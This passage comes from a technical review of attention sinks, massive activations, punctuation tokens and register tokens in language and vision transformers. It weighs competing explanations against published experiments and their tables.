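One measure of mixing is how strongly a small change in token i's embedding affects token j's final state. An upper bound on this influence multiplies the attention weights along each route from i to j through the layers, then adds up the products. For example, a two-step route with a weight of 0.2 at each step has a product of 0.04. If a sink shrinks both weights tenfold, the product falls to 0.0004, so the sink's effect compounds with depth.

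A sink can prevent mixing only if it has no information to pass on. Under the causal mask, the first token can't receive information from later tokens, so it can't pass any of it on. A sink that collected a summary of the text would spread it to every token that attended to it, causing the mixing it is supposed to prevent. The anti-mixing account therefore fits a sink that holds a constant much better than one that stores information about the text.

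In their main experiment, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a short biography of Shakespeare. They replaced "greatest" with "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how much the states of all tokens changed in each layer. The change spread much further when they left out the BOS token. The model also distributed its attention over more tokens.

However, leaving out BOS may do more than increase mixing. The paper's own small models trained with BOS always first became almost useless without it. If Gemma 7B depends on BOS in a similar way, the experiment compares a working model with a broken one, which could react strongly to a changed word for reasons other than increased mixing.

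Their account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts, because there is more to mix. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, varying only the training sequence length. The models trained on 128-token sequences had practically no sinks, and those trained on longer sequences had many, although all the models reached similar losses. This is better evidence than the Gemma test because none of the models was missing a token it had learned to rely on.

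They found a similar trend with size in the Llama 3.1 models, where they counted heads that gave the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention on average. The last column follows from their figures:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink | Heads per layer without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% | 17 |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% | 17 |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% | 28 |

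The share of heads with a strong sink rises, but the number of other heads in each layer does not fall. If sinks exist to offset greater depth, one would expect fewer active heads per layer in the deeper models. The no-op account explains the table at least as well, since a model with more heads can have more specialised ones that are rarely needed. (The count is crude, because a head that gives the sink 79 per cent counts as having no strong sink.)

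According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the other tokens. In the formula for the head's output, the first effect corresponds to a small 1 − a. The second plausibly corresponds to a short v₁, since a long v₁ would add the same large vector to every token and make their states more alike.

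An intervention in the paper supports this division. With massive activations completely suppressed, removing the sink's value vector could bring the sink back. We would expect this result if massive activations help a sink mainly by keeping its value vector harmless, since a sink without a value vector wouldn't need them.

### Cancelling weak attention

The first two explanations treat v₁ as negligible. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that its direction matters even though it is short. They measure how much token j contributes to an output as

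cⱼ = aⱼ (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) cos(o, vⱼ)

where aⱼ is its attention weight and vⱼ its value vector after the head's output matrix. Within a head, the contributions sum to one, and a token that points against the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention on average but made only 14 per cent of the contribution. (They list exactly the same figures for a model with three billion parameters, so one set may be a copying error.)

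The first token's value vector also points slightly against those of other tokens. Its cosine similarity with them is about −0.2, whereas two ordinary value vectors have a similarity of about +0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that this opposition cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights.

An invented example shows why such weights can matter. Suppose ordinary values have length 1, and a head spreads 10 per cent of its attention evenly over a thousand of them. Averaging removes most of their differences and leaves mainly the direction they share, with a length of about √0.2 = 0.45, so the head's output drifts by 0.045 in that direction. If the sink receives the other 90 per cent, a value vector of length 0.11 can cancel the drift. The sink also adds about 0.09 at right angles to the drift, but later layers can easily allow for a constant addition.

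The strongest evidence for an active role is that shrinking the first token's value vector made predictions worse. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled this vector down in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B while keeping the attention weights unchanged, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero. At zero, many weak outputs also moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens.

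This shows that v₁ has some effect in that model. It doesn't show that the opposition helps, because zeroing v₁ also removes a constant that later layers may have learned to expect. A more specific test would remove only the opposing component of v₁ and, separately, an orthogonal component of equal length as a control. If removing the opposing component did much more damage, that would support cancellation.

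A second argument concerns the length of the head's output. One might expect the output to be shortest when the sink gets all the attention, but they found the minimum at a lower share. With κ as the length of w and γ as the dot product of v₁ and w, the share that gives the shortest output is

a* = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + ‖v₁‖²)

If κ = 1 and v₁ has a length of 0.3, the minimum is at a = 0.88 for a cosine of −0.2 and at a = 0.92 for a cosine of zero. Both are below 1, so an intermediate minimum doesn't require the sink to oppose anything.

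The toy model of Guo and colleagues connects cancellation with the no-op and shows how far a constant can go. In a simplified version, BOS has a score of α, and all other tokens have a score of zero. Character k occurs Mₖ times among M characters and adds ξₖ to its own prediction score. If βₖ is what BOS adds to that score, the head's total effect at a non-trigger character is

(e^α βₖ + Mₖ ξₖ) / (e^α + M)

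The head can avoid doing harm in two ways. Either α is very large and β is zero, or βₖ = −e^(−α) Mₖ ξₖ, in which case the value of BOS exactly cancels the unwanted effect of the other tokens.

The cancellation is exact only under the simplifying assumption that the counts Mₖ never change. If three characters have counts of 5, 3 and 2, every ξₖ is 1 and e^α is 100, then BOS values of −0.05, −0.03 and −0.02 cancel everything. In another text with counts of 2, 3 and 5, the same values leave errors of −0.027, 0 and +0.027. To cancel those, BOS would have to hold the character counts of each text, but the causal mask stops it from attending to the characters that follow. A constant BOS value can remove only the typical drift, though more attention to BOS makes the remaining error smaller.

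Models also may not need cancellation. Gu and colleagues' small models did just as well with a learned key whose value was fixed at zero. A model trained with an opposing v₁ may come to depend on it, even though another design would work equally well.

### Rescaling and compression

The factor 1 − a can take any value between zero and one, so a sink can reduce a head's output partially as well as turn it off. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that this rescaling is the main purpose of attention sinks, and that large activations do the same for the normalisation between blocks.

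Some channels, called residual sinks, have large values in almost every token, not only at the first position. As in a spike token, normalisation makes a large channel shrink all the others, and the larger it is, the more it shrinks them. If the other channels together have a length of 32, a value of 32 in the large channel reduces them by 29 per cent, and a value of 96 reduces them by 68 per cent. The learned factors for residual sinks are tiny, for example 0.006 against an average of about 1, so the large value rescales the other channels but contributes little itself.

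Qiu and colleagues tested this by training models with two billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In the clipped models, no value in the residual stream could exceed a fixed limit:

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
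| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 73 | 2.216 |

A gate can also rescale, and with gated attention the model trained successfully even under a limit of 10. This suggests that the standard model needs the rescaling, not the large values themselves.

The loss in the last row is 0.252 higher, which means a perplexity about 29 per cent higher. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh that predicted text slightly better than their standard one. Qiu and colleagues had to use a much lower learning rate for DynamicTanh to prevent divergence, so the training settings may explain part of the gap. Until someone explains this difference, the claim that transformers need outliers to rescale their states is too strong.

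Rescaling doesn't require input-specific content either. Residual sinks don't depend on particular inputs, and they occur in nearly all tokens, so they are not state stored at one position.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect massive activations to another phenomenon. If the hidden states of a text are the rows of a matrix, an entropy computed from its singular values measures how evenly the matrix uses different directions. In many language models this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, which is the "compression valley". They prove that a single very long row is enough to cause it:

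σ₁² ≥ M + cR

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, M is the squared length of the first token's state, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other states. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other states line up with the first.

In the earlier example, the spike token has a length of 1,581 and ordinary tokens have a length of 32. In a text of 64 tokens, the spike token accounts for about 97.5 per cent of the total squared length, so the entropy is low even if the other 63 states are unrelated to one another.

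To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block adds to BOS in Llama 3 8B. The BOS state was then at most twice as long as the other tokens' states, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 as usual, and the sinks disappeared. In this model, one early step produces all three effects. In the toy models of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, switching to a simpler training algorithm removed the very long states but not the sinks.

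Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information broadly in the first fifth of their layers, compress it until about 85 per cent of the depth, and then refine it for prediction. The theorem supports the compression step less than the word "compress" suggests. They report that cR is small compared with M in the compressed layers, so the low entropy comes mainly from one long row. Computing the entropy without that row would show whether the model also compresses the other tokens' states.

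The entropy result depends only on the first token's length, so the token doesn't have to store a summary of the text. The massive activation also appears in the same layer for every prompt, but the amount of attention the sink receives varies with the prompt.

### Which measurements would separate the accounts?

A single head can fit several of these explanations. Switching a head off is the extreme case of rescaling, where 1 − a is close to zero. A head that is off also limits mixing, because it passes nothing between tokens. A short opposing v₁ can cancel part of the head's remaining output. The explanations differ over which effect makes sinks useful enough for training to produce them.

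One could test these accounts by deleting the sink and multiplying each head's output by that head's average value of 1 − a. Overall mixing would stay about as low as before, but the scaling factor would no longer vary between tokens. This should do little damage if the anti-mixing account is right, but a lot if the no-op or rescaling account is right, because both depend on the factor changing at the right tokens.

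Training experiments could also separate the two explanations. In a task like Bigram-Backcopy, researchers could vary how often triggers occur while keeping sequence length fixed, then vary sequence length while keeping trigger frequency fixed. If sinks are mainly no-ops, they should weaken as triggers become more common. If they mainly limit mixing, sequence length should affect them more than trigger frequency does.

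None of the four accounts requires v₁ to vary from text to text, so they all predict that replacing it with its average over many texts would do no harm. This is trivially true for a constant BOS, but the prediction could fail for a sink later in the text or in a model without a causal mask.

### Heavily attended positions with ordinary values

These explanations apply to positions whose values are short or nearly constant, but a position can receive a large share of attention without meeting either condition. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined a robotics model, π0.5, which receives camera images and an instruction and plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each action. Earlier work had described the first and last action tokens as sinks because they draw extra attention.

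On average, the two tokens receive 5.4 per cent of the attention that goes to action tokens, compared with 4 per cent under an even split, though the excess reaches 11.7 percentage points at its highest. Zheng and colleagues traced the excess to position encoding, because removing the rotation in the first layer removed the excess there. The two tokens' value vectors are about as long as those of other action tokens, and their contributions to the attention output are about 50 per cent larger than average.

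The opening BOS token in the same model does look like a typical sink, with heavy attention, a short value and massive activations. To compare the two cases, Zheng and colleagues ran 250 simulated kitchen tasks for each intervention. "Replaced" means that they substituted values from a different scene, which for the action tokens changed only the direction of the vectors:

| Tokens | Intervention | Change in success rate |
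|---|---|---|
| First and last action | Values set to zero | +2.8 points |
| First and last action | Values replaced | −3.6 points |
| Third and fourth action | Values replaced | −28.4 points |
| BOS | Value set to zero | +13.2 points |
| BOS | Value replaced | 0.0 points |

The first two changes are within the range of chance, although two other replacement scenes also lowered success, by 3.2 and 7.2 points. Ordinary values therefore don't make the two end tokens important for control. (The robot carries out only the first five of the 50 planned actions, so the last one never runs.)

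The value of BOS varies slightly from scene to scene, but the policy works equally well with a value from another scene. The value therefore acts as a nearly constant bias, and it does not seem to help, since success improved without it. Success also improved in a second run, but by only 6 points.

BOS in this model doesn't fit the usual explanations well. Deleting it and letting the other attention weights grow changed the planned actions by a median of 0.036, while zeroing its value changed them by a median of 0.238. Deletion should have caused the larger change if BOS mainly rescaled the other values. Deleting BOS also left the differences among the 50 planned actions at 98.7 per cent of their normal size, so BOS isn't what keeps the action tokens distinct.

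That depends on the pattern of attention among the action tokens themselves. When Zheng and colleagues made this attention uniform, the differences shrank to 2.4 per cent of their normal size. In a separate run on three tasks, the same change cut the success rate from 38.7 to 4 per cent.

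## Do punctuation marks and later sinks summarise the text before them?

Unlike the first token, a full stop can attend to the text before it. In the prompt "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", the first full stop could record that Harry is tall. The model could not update that record later, but it could write a more complete one at the second full stop.

Ordinary words can also collect information from earlier text, but punctuation marks are more likely to hold a summary because they have little meaning of their own to represent and come at the end of a sentence or clause. Some are also attention sinks, so many later tokens would receive any summary they held.

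### Rebuilding a text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text a decoder can recover from a single token. They ran a language model on a text and collected one token's hidden states from all layers. A trained layer and a small network combined these states into one vector, eᵢ. A trainable copy of the original model then received eᵢ and tried to reproduce everything before the token. The token's score is

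Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the preceding tokens. A lower score means a better reconstruction.

The decoder's training data was mainly simple stories, textbooks and code, and the scores came from random fragments of Wikipedia articles. Across models of different sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation marks had the lowest average scores, while nouns were among the highest.

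This is good evidence that these tokens hold information from earlier tokens. A full stop has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so its state can contain information about the preceding words only if attention has moved it there. The decoder is a language model and can guess common phrases, but this helps it with every kind of token, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

The result doesn't show that the model keeps the information for later tokens, because each state also has to support the prediction of the next token. A model needs a good deal of context to choose a noun after "She put the", but it can easily guess "on" after "She put the kettle". The state at "the" may be rich in context only because the model needs that context to predict the noun.

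Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted minor words and punctuation from the input and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k scatters facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. The table averages their results for four models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Stopwords are common function words such as "and", "the" and "in".

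| Deleted from the input | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stopwords | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.0% | 34.2% |

The drops in benchmark scores don't closely match the reconstruction scores. Determiners were among the best tokens to reconstruct from, yet deleting articles lowered scores by little more than one point on either benchmark. Deleting stopwords lowered them by about five to six points, but words such as "in" and "on" can convey facts that a question asks about. The GPT-4o condition was meant to preserve meaning, but the edited text still looks unlike normal writing. Since deletion removes the word along with its hidden state, the experiment can't isolate the effect of losing stored content.

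### Erasing and swapping the states of punctuation marks

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports several interventions on hidden states, which leave the text unchanged. It cites Tigges and colleagues (2023), who found that punctuation marks collect information about a text's sentiment. It also cites Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) for the idea that punctuation gives a model extra steps of computation, whatever the marks mean. Those extra steps would be another reason why deleting punctuation lowers accuracy.

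Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model (1.3 billion) and a Gemma model (2 billion) on RuleTaker, a set of small logic puzzles like the one about Harry. The possible answers are "True", "False" and "Unknown". After fine-tuning, all three models answered at least 93 per cent of held-out questions correctly.

The researchers then set hidden states to zero at each layer. They called punctuation necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the full stops and the question mark, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed everything except punctuation. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, but in only the first of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma it was not both in any layer, although it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17.

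The GPT-2 result may be weaker evidence for summaries than it seems, because in the last five layers it depends mainly on the question mark. Keeping only that token preserved accuracy there, and zeroing only that token destroyed it. The question mark comes last in the example prompts. If the model produces its answer at the last token, the relevant information has to reach that token by the final layers in any case, and the other tokens are no longer needed. The same thing happens with the classification token in a vision transformer.

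Full stops, by contrast, were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. Zeroing them lowered accuracy, but keeping only them was not enough to maintain it. Being necessary does not mean that they held information the model lacked elsewhere. At layer 4, the question mark alone was sufficient, so it already held what the model needed, yet accuracy was low when only the full stops were zeroed. Zeroing them must therefore have done some other kind of damage.

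Chauhan and colleagues kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and restored a growing share of the other tokens, from one in fifteen to four in five. Accuracy gradually fell as more tokens returned, and they suggest that these tokens "dilute" the question mark. Perhaps the full stops had been absorbing attention, as sinks do, and without them the question mark took in too much from ordinary words. If so, the full stops need not hold a summary, because a constant could absorb attention just as well.

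Two other results suggest caution about the zeroing method. In layer 7 of GPT-2, keeping only the full stops preserved accuracy. But the causal mask prevents full stops before a question from carrying information about it. Unless the prompts also had a full stop after the question, the model must have got many answers right without any information about the question. In DeepSeek's last layer, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary. No attention follows that layer, so if the model takes its answer from one token, punctuation should be both sufficient and necessary, or neither.

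Swapping states is a better test, because the model produces the substitute state in normal use. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of the full stop after "Dave is nice" in one prompt with the state of the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another. They asked "Is Ben purple?" and checked whether the answer matched the second prompt. In DeepSeek, the match rate was just above 20 per cent in the earliest layers, jumped to about 60 per cent at layer 4 and fell back to 20 per cent. The rate also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. The swap had little effect in Gemma at any layer.

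They also swapped the words of the first sentence and left its full stop unchanged. This worked well in the earliest layers but much less well in later ones, and in GPT-2 and DeepSeek the decline coincided with the peak in the effect of swapping the full stop. This pattern is consistent with the first layers moving the fact from the words to the full stop, where later tokens read it. Once they have read it, changing the full stop makes little difference.

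The scoring probably overstates the transfer. Some questions tested only whether the original fact had disappeared, so the expected answer could be "Unknown", which a model confused by the swap might give without having received the new fact. But general confusion wouldn't easily explain a sharp peak at one layer, so the swap is the best evidence here that a full stop can hold information from its sentence and that later computation uses it. The effect appeared in two small models fine-tuned on short, separate facts, but not in the third model. Training on such facts may encourage this kind of storage.

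### Catch, tag and release

A later sink could be useful without summarising the text before it. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) regard the first-token sink as a bias or an off switch, as others do, but propose that some later sinks label the tokens after them. Such a sink "catches" the attention of a group of tokens, and its value vector adds the same "tag" to each of their hidden states. The tagged tokens are then "released" into the residual stream, where later layers can pick them out by their tag.

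They looked for the three steps in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs clustered according to which sink a token attended to. The inputs to the feed-forward block in layer 17 were grouped similarly. These groupings are consistent with tagging, but they don't show that layer 17 uses them. Tokens that attend to the same sink also tend to be neighbours in the text, so they may resemble each other for other reasons.

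The mechanism is easiest to follow in their toy problem, where the model receives a list of numbers containing a separator and has to output the average of the numbers after the separator. Each input starts as a pair whose second entry holds the tag. A number x starts as (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −s), where s is large.

In the first attention layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their pairs. This is xy + 1 for two numbers x and y, and s for a number and the separator. If s is large enough, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to the separator. The value matrix drops the first entry and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator adds (0, s) to those numbers. Numbers before the separator can attend only to numbers, so they receive (0, 1).

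For the list 5, 1, separator, 2, 4, with s = 40, the steps are:

| Token | Start | Added by layer 1 | After layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (0, 1) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −40) | (0, 40) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (0, 40) | (2, 39) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (0, 40) | (4, 39) | 0.5 |

In the simplest version of the second layer, the last token scores each token by multiplying its own tag by that token's tag. The two tagged numbers each score 39 × 39 = 1,521 and all other tokens score 0, so the tagged numbers share the attention equally. The values are the first entries, so the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

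The separator has the same state, (0, −40), in every list, so it contains no information about the numbers before or after it and fails even the test of variation. The useful information is which tokens come after the separator. Those tokens compute this by attending to the separator, and they store the result in their own states. A constant BOS token can similarly help later tokens compute their positions.

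Zhang, Khan and Papyan prove that the output approaches the correct average as s grows. They say that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism, but their theorem only shows that these weights solve the task. It doesn't rule out other solutions, whereas Ran-Milo's proof for the trigger task does.

Their evidence that real models benefit comes from pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights. In their account, sinks depend on low-rank parts of the attention matrices, which act along only a few directions. They compressed Phi-3 Medium by half in three ways. OATS explicitly keeps a low-rank part, while Wanda and SparseGPT do not. In one head of layer 36, the OATS version kept a sink from the original model that the Wanda and SparseGPT versions lost. In a head of layer 2, removing the low-rank part from the OATS version removed the sinks.

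They then gave each compressed model MMLU questions preceded by zero to five worked examples. Without examples, the three models scored about the same. As the number of examples grew, OATS outscored the other two, and SparseGPT did not improve. Zhang, Khan and Papyan argue that a model needs tags to distinguish the examples.

That is a plausible use for tags, but pruning changes the whole model. The low-rank part may also preserve other functions that help with worked examples, such as copying an answer format. A narrower test would keep the weights and attention unchanged and give all later sinks the same value vector. If the model then stopped learning from the examples, that learning probably depends on the differences between tags.

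A tag could hold more than a group label. The September 2025 revision of *Attention Sinks* reports that probes can read meaningful information from the tags, including whether a statement is true. If a full stop added one vector after a true statement and another after a false one, its tag would give every token it caught a very short summary of the statement. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information.

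### Full stops that spike and full stops that do not

These findings seem to conflict with work on massive activations by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. A delimiter with a massive activation attends mostly to itself and ends up with nearly the same normalised state as any other token with one, so it is poorly suited to storing a summary.

Separating the delimiters that spike from those that don't resolves most of the conflict. In Llama 2 7B, only the first full stop or line break spikes, so the rest can gather information from their sentences. Razzhigaev and colleagues average over all punctuation, so their low reconstruction scores mostly reflect marks that don't spike. In GPT-2, a token becomes a sink almost entirely because it comes first, so the full stops that Chauhan and colleagues swapped probably didn't spike either.

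The decoder of Razzhigaev and colleagues could reconstruct text well even from a full stop whose activations spike, because it receives states from all layers, including those before the spike. It can also learn to ignore the spike channels and amplify the rest. The model's own blocks respond only weakly to the content in those other channels, so the decoder may recover text that later tokens can hardly use.

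Spiking is also a problem for catch, tag and release. Two sinks with nearly identical states have nearly identical value vectors, so they would give their groups the same tag. But the two sinks in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium produced separate clusters, so they must have added different vectors. Their states may not yet be nearly identical at that layer, or the value matrices may turn the small remaining differences into different tags.

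Researchers need to measure spiking and content on the same tokens to settle this. Razzhigaev and colleagues group tokens by part of speech, without separating those that spike from those that don't. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measure how similar spike tokens are to one another, but not how much text a decoder can recover from them. One could record each full stop's largest activation and its attention to itself, then try the reconstruction and the swap at each layer. If the explanation above is right, swapping a full stop's state should transfer facts when the full stop doesn't spike and have almost no effect when it does.

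### Sinks that form halfway through the network

Some tokens could belong to both groups at different depths. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied tokens that become sinks only in the middle layers. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one text looked normal up to layer 22. Their hidden states then grew enormously and turned towards the BOS state.

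Tokens like these, which Wong and colleagues call secondary sinks, can collect information for more than twenty layers before the change. They tend to be tokens with little meaning of their own and can occur anywhere in a text. Several Qwen models have them, but Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and CodeLlama do not. They draw less attention than BOS and last for 2 to 22 layers.

The change seems to discard information. Wong and colleagues collected the inputs to the feed-forward block that causes the change for 250 of these tokens, and extracted the main directions in which those inputs vary. When they fed these directions through the block one at a time, the outputs all pointed the same way. Inputs that differ in direction therefore produce outputs that differ mainly in length. A longer output makes the sink stronger and longer-lasting, but a length can encode very little about a text. After the change,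 the tokens also have short value vectors, so they add little to the tokens that attend to them.

In DeepSeek-14B, the secondary sinks appear in the middle layers, where attention to BOS is lowest. Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for the decline in attention to BOS, which would give them a similar role. The sinks became more prominent in the Qwen2 models after further training on mathematics. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the sinks support reasoning, but how they affect the model's output is still unknown.

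Short-lived secondary sinks are the most interesting case for storage. A primary spike token keeps its large values until near the end of the network. If a secondary sink's large values disappear after only two layers, whatever the token collected earlier returns to full strength with many layers left. Swapping the token's state between two texts before, during and after the spike would show whether later tokens use that content.

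## What information do outlier tokens in vision transformers hold?

A patch in a vision transformer can collect information from the whole image in every layer, whereas a sink in a causal language model can draw only on earlier text. A patch that shows only sky can therefore receive information about an aircraft in the middle of the image, and later layers can revise that information.

### Where and when the outliers appear

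LOST, a method that locates objects from a model's patch features without using labels, worked well on the image model DINO but poorly on its successor, DINOv2. This difference led Darcet and colleagues to discover that a few patches in DINOv2 had about ten times the usual norm, while DINO had no such outliers.

In DINOv2-g, the largest version, the outliers separated from the other patches around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after a third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them.

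Outliers appear mainly on patches that resemble their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues measured this resemblance straight after the embedding step, before any attention, so the resemblance comes from the image itself. The model can overwrite such a patch while losing little information, because its neighbours show nearly the same thing.

### What linear probes find

Darcet and colleagues first used linear probes to test for local information, meaning the patch's own position and pixels:

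| Probe | Normal patches | Outlier patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Position, average distance from the true one | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixels, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 |

The model adds a position vector to every patch at the input, so the outliers lose much of their position information in the network. They keep some of it, since an accuracy of 22.8 per cent is far above chance.

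For global information, the researchers picked one patch token at random from each image and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of their 14 datasets:

| Dataset | Normal patch | Outlier patch | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
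| Textures | 63.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Places205 (types of scene) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

A patch of plain background doesn't show an aircraft's model, so attention must have brought that information from elsewhere in the image. Outlier tokens in DINOv2-g therefore pass the tests of varying with the input and holding information from other positions, which the first token of a causal language model cannot pass.

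The size of the gap depends partly on how much can be predicted from a normal patch, which also receives some context from the rest of the image. In CIFAR-10, that context is enough to tell a bird from a lorry, so an outlier can hardly do better. Two aircraft models, however, may differ only in fuselage length, which a token that mainly represents one small part of the image will rarely capture.

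This doesn't explain the small gap on ImageNet, where normal patches are far from the ceiling. The amount of training data may also matter. ImageNet and Places205 have over a million training images each, while the aircraft dataset has fewer than ten thousand, and a probe trained on more examples can detect a weaker signal. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on DINOv2-g with only 200,000 images (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026). Outliers scored 68.3 per cent, almost as before, but normal patches fell to 50.0 per cent. Other details of the two experiments differ, so this is only a likely explanation. If it is right, the gap reflects both how much information there is and how easily a probe can extract it.

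The probes support the claim by Darcet and colleagues that the model stores global information in redundant patches. Interventions are needed to show that the model also retrieves this information.

### Moving the information into registers

If patches become outliers because the model has no free position for global information, adding registers should make the outliers disappear. Darcet and colleagues added registers to DeiT-III (which learns from class labels), OpenCLIP (which learns to match images with captions) and DINOv2, and discarded the registers' outputs. The outlier patches disappeared in all three models.

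When registers were added to DINOv2, the high norms and the information moved from outlier patches to the registers. In a model without registers, aircraft could be identified from outlier patches with 73.3 per cent accuracy. In a model with one register, there were no outlier patches, and accuracy using the register was 71.1 per cent. Accuracy using normal patches was about 15 per cent in both models.

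Registers affected tasks that depend on local detail more than they affected classification. In this table, lower is better for depth error, and the last column gives the percentage of images in which LOST located an object correctly:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUd) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
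| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |

One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though the researchers used four in most experiments. Even with registers, DINOv2 did not reach the 61.9 per cent that LOST achieves with the original DINO.

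Object discovery got slightly worse in OpenCLIP with registers. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors of that model's attention heads. Even without registers, the outliers stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values, so registers had little to remove there. The value matrix apparently maps what makes these patches unusual to nearly zero. Sinks in language models similarly combine a distinctive key with a value vector of small norm. But global information in the outliers' other channels could still pass through the value matrix, and a map of the values would not show it.

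(*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the high norms to a small set of neurons, which makes it possible to add registers without any training (2025).)

### Nearly identical vectors can still differ between images

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about DINOv2, that high-norm tokens do not depend on the image, because they found that these tokens point in almost the same direction across images. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, showed that both observations can be true. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few channels with extreme values dominate that figure. The normalisation before attention scales those channels down, and the key and value matrices can filter them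 out.

A rough calculation shows that this register's states can have a similarity of 0.9989 across images and still contain an image-specific part large enough for a probe to detect. Suppose each state is a constant plus an image-specific part, and the image-specific parts of different images are unrelated. The image-specific part then makes up 0.11 per cent of the state's squared length, or about 3.3 per cent of its length. Because this register is about ten times as long as other tokens, its image-specific part would be about a third as long as an ordinary token's entire hidden state.

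Registers hold information about an image's general appearance as well as its class. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, predicted properties of an image from the average of its DINOv2 patch tokens, with and without the four registers. Adding the registers raised the explained variance in average colour from 73.5 to 82.0 per cent. A decoder trained to rebuild images from the registers alone recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) likewise links features specific to registers with lighting and motion blur.

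Tokens with higher norms do not always hold more information. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applied linear probes to the registers of image generators and found that those with the highest norms gave the lowest accuracy, while those with moderate norms held varied information about the image. In these models, some registers seem to absorb large norms while others store information.

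### Which findings hold in other models?

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the main probes on a wider range of models. In each one, they counted the 2 per cent of patches with the highest norms as outliers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two models process images in stages of decreasing resolution:

| Model | ImageNet class, normal | ImageNet class, outlier | Position, normal | Position, outlier |
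|---|---|---|---|---|
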